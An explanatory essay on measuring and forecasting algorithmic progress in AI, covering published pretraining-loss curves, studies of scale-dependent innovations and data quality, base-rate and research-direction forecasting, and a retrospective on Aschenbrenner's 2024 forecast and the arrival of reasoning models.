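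METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar change at Anthropic. Scores for the company's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR thought AI help with the research had probably caused much of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot properly check this judgment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

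The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist gives a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024). The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such change at the time. Progress roughly doubled in speed once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic, rather than twice across the whole industry. Anthropic may have gained later from the large-scale reasoning training that had already helped OpenAI.

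The forecast also depends on the choice of trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a line that jumps suddenly at Mythos, Anthropic's new and larger family of models, and then rises 1.63 times as steeply as before also fits the data quite well.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI assistance is speeding up research, better models should speed it up further, and a straight-line forecast will be too low. If Anthropic was catching up on a known method, there is no reason to expect another doubling. If part of the change was a jump to a larger model, some of it may not reflect better algorithms. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanations are right, because AECI measures capability and not the compute needed to reach it.

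### What can the published loss curves show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published a different kind of record, the pretraining losses of their models. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded in December with his company's figures. Both companies had previously kept these numbers secret because competitors could use them to see a company's progress clearly.

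Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is calculated on text the model has not seen. For each token (a word or part of a word), researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.91, or about 40 percent.

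OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 and 48 percent for the unreleased model.

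Most of the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast made by extending the trend from 2025 would have been badly wrong within a few months.

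OpenAI's curve cannot show whether algorithmic progress accelerated sevenfold. Loss falls when a company uses better methods and also when it uses more compute, and the chart does not include compute. Raschka says he would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The same drop in loss can imply different amounts of algorithmic progress, depending on how much more compute the newer model used. In an invented example, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.05 with OpenAI's methods of 2024. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 with those methods would then take about 700 times as much compute. If Astra used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, better methods account for a factor of about 70. If it used a hundred times as much, they account for a factor of only about 7.

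The timing could also reflect how OpenAI scheduled its work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. On gw's account, the ideas arrived at an ordinary pace but their effects on the loss appeared together. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that it should be the default explanation until there is a better one. That seems right, because it relies mostly on information that was already public and doesn't require any change in the pace of research.

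There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it was, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

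Anthropic's figures are much lower than OpenAI's, but the two can't be compared directly because they come from different tests. 机器之心 reports that the loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. A rough calculation gives a fall of 0.018 a year between the first two models and 0.043 a year between the last two. This acceleration of about 2.4× is much smaller than OpenAI's, and it is uncertain because it depends on a few models of different sizes and compares a released model with an unreleased one.

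Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This ceiling limits how much of the improvement extra compute could explain, so it is better evidence of algorithmic progress than OpenAI's curve alone. It is not enough to calculate a rate of progress, which would require each model's compute and loss.

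Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses, so it can rank two models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower AECI score (137 against 149). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Conversely, the capability index showed little of OpenAI's pretraining gains in 2026.

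METR's hypothesis for why the index did not accelerate with the loss is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR proposed this in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 by about February 2027 and 0.68 by about March if it kept up its pace since February 2026. At its 2022 to 2025 pace, it would reach them in about April 2028 and March 2029. If gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog, the true dates are probably somewhere in between.

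Even with a correct forecast of the loss, we would not know what the models could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

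## Does the trend consist of many small steps or a few large ones?

A trend is safer to extend if it came from many small innovations than from a few large ones. Suppose better methods made training about 14,000 times as efficient over a decade. If the gain came from 100 innovations worth 1.1× each, a forecaster can extend the trend without identifying the next ones. If the next decade brought only 90, efficiency would rise about 5,300×, and 110 would raise it about 36,000×. But two discoveries worth about 117× each would have produced the same total gain. If such discoveries arrive at random at the same average rate, there is a 14 percent chance that the next decade brings none, and so no gain in efficiency.

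In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether progress in language models consists of many small steps or a few large ones. They set out to explain the 22,000-fold total gain in pretraining efficiency that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for 2012 to 2023.

### Swapping new components for old ones

Their first experiments used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from applying normalization, which keeps a layer's numbers in a stable range, before each layer's main computation instead of after it. A newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave 1.67×, a newer way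 of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Different learning rate schedules made less than a 5 percent difference.

Together, these changes gave a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. The separate effects of four of the changes predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, in what they call the Retro Transformer, the difference was only 1.33×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted an advantage of 21.7×, but the measured advantage was 7.9×.

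They attribute this to the parts of a design being suited to each other. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. For the same reason, multiplying the published gains of separate innovations tends to overstate their joint effect.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for some other innovations from the literature: about 2× for mixture-of-experts (a design in which only part of the model processes each token), 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total at small scale is below 100×, which leaves most of the 22,000× unexplained.

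They then tested whether the gains grow with scale, using Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million. As compute increased, the gap between the modern and Retro Transformers stayed roughly constant, but the gap between the modern Transformer and the LSTM grew. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed about six to eight times as much compute as the modern Transformer, depending on how this is calculated. To reach the better loss of 4.4, it needed 26 times as much.

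### How one old discovery can look like yearly progress

The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its compute efficiency gain grows with training compute. To see how this affects a trend, suppose a new design replaces an old one in year 0, and nobody improves the methods again. Companies quadruple their training compute every year, and each quadrupling multiplies the new design's advantage by 1.5.

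| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute the old design would need (FLOP) | Gain over the old design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10× |
| 1 | 4 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^21 | 15× |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 22.5× |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 34× |

An analyst who compares each year's model with the old design will measure a 50 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency every year, while one who compares it with the new design will measure no gain after year 0. Both calculations are correct. Gundlach and colleagues found the same contrast when they extrapolated their own results for a series of ever larger modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts. Efficiency grew 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and did not grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

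The effect comes from the shape of the scaling curves. The part of the loss above an unavoidable minimum, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9, falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is an exponent that depends on the design. Switching between designs with the same α gives the same efficiency gain at every scale, but if the new design has a larger α, the gain grows in proportion to C^(α_new/α_old − 1). In the table, α_new is about 29 percent larger than α_old.

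The yearly gain in the example depends entirely on growth in compute. If companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs after year 3, measured progress would stop too, and a forecaster who had attributed it to a steady flow of new ideas would be badly wrong.

The second scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The earlier rule was mistaken partly because it came from small experiments, where the two rules gave similar results. Following it wasted a lot of compute only in much larger runs.

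### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023. They estimated a total gain since 2012 of 6,930× in the first version of the paper, then lowered it to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, in a November 2026 revision. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of the revised total, and adding the Chinchilla correction brings this to 88 percent. These shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The corresponding factors are about 350× for the Transformer, 3.7× for Chinchilla and 2.6× for everything else.

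The 350× figure is an extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate assumes that the curves keep their shape while compute increases about 100,000-fold. Anson Ho, in his survey for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The result is also very sensitive to the fitted exponents. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction could put the total as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×.

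The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. As a precedent, they note that researchers long thought a simple optimizer was much worse than a newer one for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it perform almost as well.

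The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the advantage over the LSTM grew within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested and the small-scale gains from the other components were modest. Their paper may still understate the gains from some innovations. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares their constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts with estimates from two other studies of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. If those estimates are right, the trend contains at least three large steps.

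Forethought also calculates how much the growth in compute contributed. In the first version of the paper, the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400×. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155×, so efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155× comes from the Transformer, without which there would have been little progress at that scale.

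### Is it mostly better data?

Scale-dependence cannot explain all of the progress. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his survey without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. The best-known argument for the role of data is Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which focuses much more on the mathematics, code and knowledge questions that benchmarks test. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, so it probably retains more obscure material, such as old forum posts, that benchmarks don't test.

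Millidge argued from experience and admitted that he had no detailed evidence. As a test, he proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind and found a larger gain from data than from model designs.

The two separate gains multiply to about 44×, but when Patel and Han changed both the design and the data from 2019 to 2025 versions, they measured a combined gain of about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. As with Gundlach and colleagues' components, the separate gains overstate the combined one. The data gain may also be smaller for leading models. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while large models can absorb lower-quality text and need far more text overall.

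The two explanations partly concern different measurements. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate was based on how well models predict text, and better training data probably improves prediction of a fixed set of ordinary text only modestly. The Transformer and Chinchilla therefore more plausibly explain that trend. Data is a better explanation for trends in benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training on material that resembles the questions.

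If progress comes from data, it probably consists of many small steps. A company can buy more expert answers, build more practice environments and test more filters, so the trend should depend on spending and be fairly smooth. But these gains could still run out. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. They did not test whether text written by AI models can extend the supply, which remains an open question.

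### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress since 2018 into five categories:

- **Core learning methods**, such as architectures and optimizers. Beyond the Transformer itself, he thinks these have probably given less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
- **Methods for handling long texts**, which he considers important but cannot quantify.
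- **Optimizations** for particular hardware and model sizes. These take constant work but have a ceiling, since a chip cannot be more than 100 percent busy.
- **Better data**, including text generated by larger models.
- **Changes that efficiency does not describe well**, such as reasoning training and the ability to use images or tools.

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from core methods, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from data. He chose these factors to fit the total and did not measure them, so the example shows that his breakdown is possible but not that it is right.

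Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described useful ideas as much more plentiful. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, he says that leading companies regularly find improvements, often small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium (about 2×) and occasionally very large (about 10×). He guessed that the total was about 4× a year. On a logarithmic scale, one 10× improvement is worth about thirteen small ones, so even on his account a few ideas could produce most of the progress.

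Byrnes finds it implausible that methods alone could have sustained gains close to 4× a year for seven years, or about 16,000× in total. He suspects double counting. A company that buys more chips can lose efficiency because the chips have to exchange more data. If it then writes better code to recover the loss, it might count the recovery as algorithmic progress, even though the code only made the larger cluster as efficient as the old one. This is a guess about how Amodei counts. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and Amodei can see unpublished methods that Byrnes can't.

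A commenter challenging Byrnes listed 15 newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon, which the commenter credited with a gain of about 2×. Byrnes raised his estimate for core methods from 3–5× to 10× after such feedback. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covered only 2012 to 2023, so most of these methods were outside its scope. The paper's finding of a few large steps may therefore not hold after 2023.

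Another commenter doubted that scale-dependence had distorted the 2024 estimate as much as Byrnes thought. The study included many models released after 2018, at different scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the equation should in principle have shown no progress. But newer models also tend to be larger, so the data cannot separate the effect of newer methods from the effect of scale well. For a similar reason, Ho and colleagues could not fit a version of their later Rosetta Stone model in which better methods make capability rise more steeply with compute.

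### What if companies measure progress every few months?

Davidson accepts that many innovations are scale-dependent but argues that this barely distorts companies' own measurements. The distortion is large when someone compares today's models with a design many years old, because compute has grown enormously since then. A company is more likely to compare its new methods with those it used a few months or a year earlier. Both sets will include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out.

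Some distortion remains, because compute also grows between one model and the next. In Davidson's hypothetical comparison of a company's 2025 and 2026 models, the usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3×. The company could remove the effect of scale by training a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. The usual calculation therefore overstates the gain by a factor of about 1.3, which is small compared with the differences between published estimates.

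Davidson is asking what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while computing hardware stayed roughly fixed, but his argument also applies to ordinary trend forecasts. If a company measures several-fold gains every year against its own recent methods, those gains cannot come from one discovery made in 2017, so the company must be finding new improvements regularly. But the numbers in the example are made up, and Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress. He asks them to publish the constant-compute figures. Until they do, outsiders must rely on public studies, which often cover long periods and are more exposed to the problem.

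### Classical algorithms improve in leaps

Computer science has a longer record of algorithmic progress outside AI. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each consisting of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. It counts a new algorithm as an improvement if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the input, n, for example as n log n instead of n².

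On average, an algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families barely improved, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because a problem that had needed exponentially many steps became manageable. For an input of a million items, the median family improved by 15 percent a year, which is not typical of either group.

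One of the leaps was in algorithms for building optimal binary search trees, which arrange items so that lookups take as few steps as possible on average. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³ steps, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to about n log n. Fifty years later, nobody had found an exact method whose running time grows more slowly, so a forecast made in 1972 by extending the trend would have been wrong for that whole period.

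The size of an algorithmic improvement also often depends on the size of the problem. An algorithm that takes log₂ n steps instead of n does half the work for 4 items and a quarter of the work for 16. Algorithms for finding the nearest point in a dataset have improved by a total of 15× for 100 points and about 4 million× for 100 million.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Sherry and Thompson's definition leaves out any algorithm that is, say, twice as fast at every input size, so it omits many small steps and makes progress look more abrupt. Exact problems can also reach a provable limit. *Algorithm Improvement* (2022), a keynote talk on the same research, reports that nearly two-thirds of the problems already had algorithms with the best possible growth rate. No equivalent limit is known for language models. The comparison still gives reason for caution about averages, because a field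 can have a healthy average rate of progress while a particular problem goes long periods without any.

### What two large steps can support

If a few discoveries produced most of the trend, a forecaster can treat them as events and estimate how often they happen. Suppose there were two large steps in ten years, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues' account implies. The base rate is 2/10, or 0.2 a year. If steps arrive at random at a constant rate, the expected number in the next three years is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is:

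1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 45 percent

This is a reasonable starting point, but two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.024 to 0.72 events a year, which corresponds to a 7 to 89 percent chance of a large step within three years.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a breakthrough. The Chinchilla correction's 3.7× gain is no larger than a typical year of progress on several estimates, so it may be too small to include. Leaving it out gives one step in ten years and a 26 percent chance. Keeping it and adding mixture-of-experts and reasoning training gives four steps and a 70 percent chance. A forecaster should decide what counts before looking at the list, because otherwise she can choose criteria that give the answer she wants. Even a well-chosen rate doesn't predict the size of the next step, since one of the two steps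 in the original count was worth about a hundred times as much as the other.

The rate of large steps may not be constant either. Forethought argues that larger training runs make scale-dependent innovations easier to notice. For example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a bad implementation would clearly beat an LSTM at current scales. If so, large steps should come more often while compute is growing quickly and less often if growth slows. A base rate from the past decade would then be too high for a period when companies could no longer expand their training runs.

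## How is a breakthrough forecast from a list of untapped research directions?

A base rate gives the chance that some large step will come, but it uses nothing that researchers know about the ideas that might produce one. A direction forecast starts from those ideas. The forecaster goes through roughly these steps:

1. State the question, including what would count as success and by when.
2. List the limits of present systems and the untapped directions that might remove them.
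3. For each direction, estimate the chance that it works, the likely date and the size of the gain.
4. Look for causes that would make several directions fail together.
5. Allow for ideas and obstacles missing from the list.
6. Combine the estimates.

The last step depends on whether the breakthrough needs only one of the directions to succeed or all of them. This difference can matter more than any individual estimate.

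### Alternatives and requirements

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that any new method will cut the training compute for a given capability tenfold within three years. The forecaster lists five research directions and gives each a 20 percent chance of doing so. If the directions are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent. If they all succeed or all fail together, the chance of at least one success is only 20 percent.

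Now suppose AI needs three advances to do a certain job: a lasting memory, the ability to work on one task for days, and reliable use of a computer. If each has a 60 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.6^3, or 22 percent. That is only a third of the forecast in the first example, even though each advance is three times as likely as any of the five directions there. If either all three advances happen or none do, the chance is 60 percent.

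So a shared cause of failure lowers the chance that at least one of several alternatives succeeds, and raises the chance that all of several requirements are met. Most real cases lie between the extremes. For example, the five directions might all need an efficient way to check a model's answers, which has a 50 percent chance of becoming available. Each direction has a 40 percent chance of working if that happens and no chance otherwise. Each still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or 46 percent. Similarly, if the three advances depend on a shared condition that has a 75 percent chance of holding, and each has an 80 percent chance once it holds, the chance of all three is 0.75 × 0.8^3, or 38 percent.

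| How the directions are related | At least one of five works (20% each) | All of three work (60% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 22% |
| One shared condition, as above | 46% | 38% |
| Stand or fall together | 20% | 60% |

A forecast will be too pessimistic if the list omits an alternative, and too optimistic if it omits a requirement. If there is an independent 15 percent chance that an unlisted idea succeeds, the 46 percent in the table becomes 54 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that the job needs a fourth advance that won't arrive in time, 38 percent becomes 27 percent. Estimates of these chances are mostly guesswork, because nobody can examine an idea that is not on the list.

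If any one of several advances would be enough for a breakthrough, the breakthrough can come as soon as the first one arrives, but if all of them are required, it must wait for the last. Suppose three advances will certainly arrive within three years, and each is independently and equally likely to come in any of those years. There is a 70 percent chance that at least one arrives in the first year (1 − (2/3)^3), but only a 4 percent chance that all three do (1/3^3).

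A forecast of the gain should include a range as well as an average. If each of the five independent directions would make training ten times as efficient if it succeeded, and the gains multiply, the average on a logarithmic scale is a tenfold gain, with a 33 percent chance of no gain, a 41 percent chance of a tenfold gain and a 26 percent chance of a hundredfold gain or more. If the directions all succeed or all fail together, the average is still tenfold, but there is an 80 percent chance of no gain and a 20 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain. The upper figures are probably too high, because real gains usually overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined several components.

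### How *Situational Awareness* combined a trend with a list

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI, in June 2024. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argued that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, his rough definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The first part of his argument was a trend forecast. Training compute for the leading models had grown roughly 3× a year, or about half an order of magnitude. He thought algorithmic efficiency had improved at about the same rate, and for language models he based this on 2024 work by Ho and colleagues. He expected efficiency to rise about 100× between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the end of 2027, and effective compute to rise about 100,000× (with a range of 1,000× to 1,000,000×).

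He then added a list of "unhobbling" gains, his term for gains from methods that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. One past example was chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. He estimated that on mathematics and reasoning problems it could be equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. Other examples were tools such as a web browser and the ability to take in much longer texts.

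In 2024, models had no long-term memory and could not operate a computer as a person does. They mostly answered without thinking first, and they could not work alone on a project for days. Aschenbrenner named three ingredients, all of them necessary, that would turn a chatbot into something like a remote worker: the background knowledge a new employee picks up in the first weeks, the ability to think for much longer, and the ability to use a computer.

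His list also included alternative solutions to the same problem. Developers were running out of new internet text, which could have stalled the trend. They could try text written by models, self-play (in which a model learns by competing against itself), or other kinds of reinforcement learning, and one success might be enough. He guessed that the companies would solve the problem but saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

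He also allowed for ideas he could not name, writing that a breakthrough comparable to the Transformer, worth very roughly 10×, was possible at the high end. But he thought the supply of unhobbling gains was probably finite. A trend line has no such limit, so a forecaster can sometimes use a list to see that the easy gains are running out.

Aschenbrenner did not give a probability for each item, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his list. A reader who thought each of the three ingredients was 60 percent likely to arrive by the end of 2027 should have given the remote worker a 22 percent chance if the ingredients were independent, and a somewhat higher chance if they shared a cause. That is much less confident than his statement later in the chapter that AGI was on course for 2027, though he added that the error bars were large.

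### Longer thinking and the arrival of reasoning models

Aschenbrenner gave the most detail on longer thinking. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens in a chain of thought before it lost coherence. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, which would make this equivalent to a few minutes of human work. At that rate, tens of thousands of tokens would be half a workday, and millions would be several months. He asked what would happen if a model could use "millions of tokens to think about and work on really hard problems".

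He thought this might take only a small change in training. A little reinforcement learning could perhaps teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search through possible solutions. He estimated the size of the gain from a 2021 result by Jones on the board game Hex, where about 16 times as much compute during play could replace 10 times as much training compute. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times as much thinking would match very roughly 1,000 times as much pretraining, an increase he compared to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

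OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, about three months later, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch to another approach when the current one failed. This closely matches what Aschenbrenner had described. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for US high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time.

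He was less accurate about how much work it would take. OpenAI described o1's reinforcement learning as large-scale, and its *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that o1's successor, o3, used ten times as much training compute and still improved. The research also took years. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalled that OpenAI was convinced something in this direction would work, but the path was never clear and much of the research failed.

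Thinking time also grew more gradually than the essay's most striking example might suggest. Lightman said that o1 thought for a few minutes at a time. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* in 2025, Brown put the figure at about 15 minutes and said the goal was hours or days. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, 15 minutes comes to 90,000 tokens, or about 15 hours of human thought by Aschenbrenner's conversion. That was a large increase in a year, but still well short of the several months in the essay's example.

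Brown expected two obstacles to further growth. Longer thinking costs more, and it slows down research, because testing a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks. A forecaster estimating a date should therefore consider both how many experiments are needed and how long each will take.

A single figure for the gain was unlikely to fit every task. Brown pointed out that longer thinking doesn't help a model without web access give a date of birth it didn't learn in training. Thinking helps most when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, as in a sudoku. In OpenAI's comparison, human raters did not prefer the o1 preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. OpenAI's published results don't include a general exchange rate between thinking and pretraining, so they cannot confirm the one Aschenbrenner took from Hex.

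The trend and the list can also depend on each other. Brown thinks reasoning training would have achieved almost nothing on GPT-2, because a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps. An untapped direction can therefore fail for years and start working once ordinary progress has supplied what it lacked. A forecaster who knows why earlier attempts failed can use the trend to estimate when the direction will become practical.

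### How much was already known in June 2024?

Three months is a very short time to test a forecast, and much of the relevant information was available before Aschenbrenner published. Chain of thought was already widely used, and in 2022 Stanford researchers had introduced STaR, a method in which a model improves by creating its own training data.

There had also been leaks. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, relayed a Reuters report that a secret OpenAI project named Q* could solve grade-school mathematics problems. The report also said that researchers had warned the board in a letter, but this is doubtful. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. The project was real,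 however, and later became o1.

By May 2024, Reuters had seen an internal document about the project, which OpenAI had renamed Strawberry. Its July article, *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), reported that OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead, carry out long tasks and do research on the web using an agent that could operate a computer. One source compared the method to STaR. The plan therefore covered two of Aschenbrenner's three ingredients, longer thinking and computer use, before his essay came out.

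OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. There is no public evidence of what he knew about Strawberry, and Reuters reported that its workings were a tightly kept secret even inside the company. But even without the details, he would have had a good reason to move longer thinking up his list if he knew that colleagues were excited about a reasoning project. He complained that models did not think before they spoke, and added in a footnote, "People are working on this though!"

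*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a generally favorable review of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts, credits him with predicting a category of model that did not yet exist. This is hard to accept, because two of Reuters' sources had seen demonstrations earlier in 2024 in which Q* answered science and math questions that no commercial model could answer.

The review's other defence, that the labs had not yet agreed on the value of longer thinking, is stronger, and Brown's recollections support it. One researcher left OpenAI for a competitor after the discovery but before the announcement of o1. At the time, they thought the company was making too much of the Strawberry models, and they changed their mind only when their new colleagues reacted to o1. Brown had agreed with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that language models needed a reasoning method, but he wrongly expected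 it to take a long time, while Sutskever thought it might not be that hard.

So people with the same information and the same favourite direction could disagree by years about the date of the breakthrough. Aschenbrenner deserves credit for seeing how important longer thinking would be, but his success is much weaker evidence that an outsider could have picked the direction from a list and predicted when it would work.

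### What the evaluations graded

Nathan Delisle checked the essay's numbers after one year, in June 2025. According to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), he found that the evidence roughly supported the predicted growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the predicted trend. This is a good result for the trend part of the forecast, but the list is harder to check because, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged, there is no reliable way to convert unhobbling gains into effective compute.

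Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, reported in March that algorithmic efficiency was ahead of the predictions and benchmark results broadly met them. Tool use was on track, but the remote worker had not arrived. This is to be expected when a product has several requirements, because progress on only some of them is not enough to deliver it.

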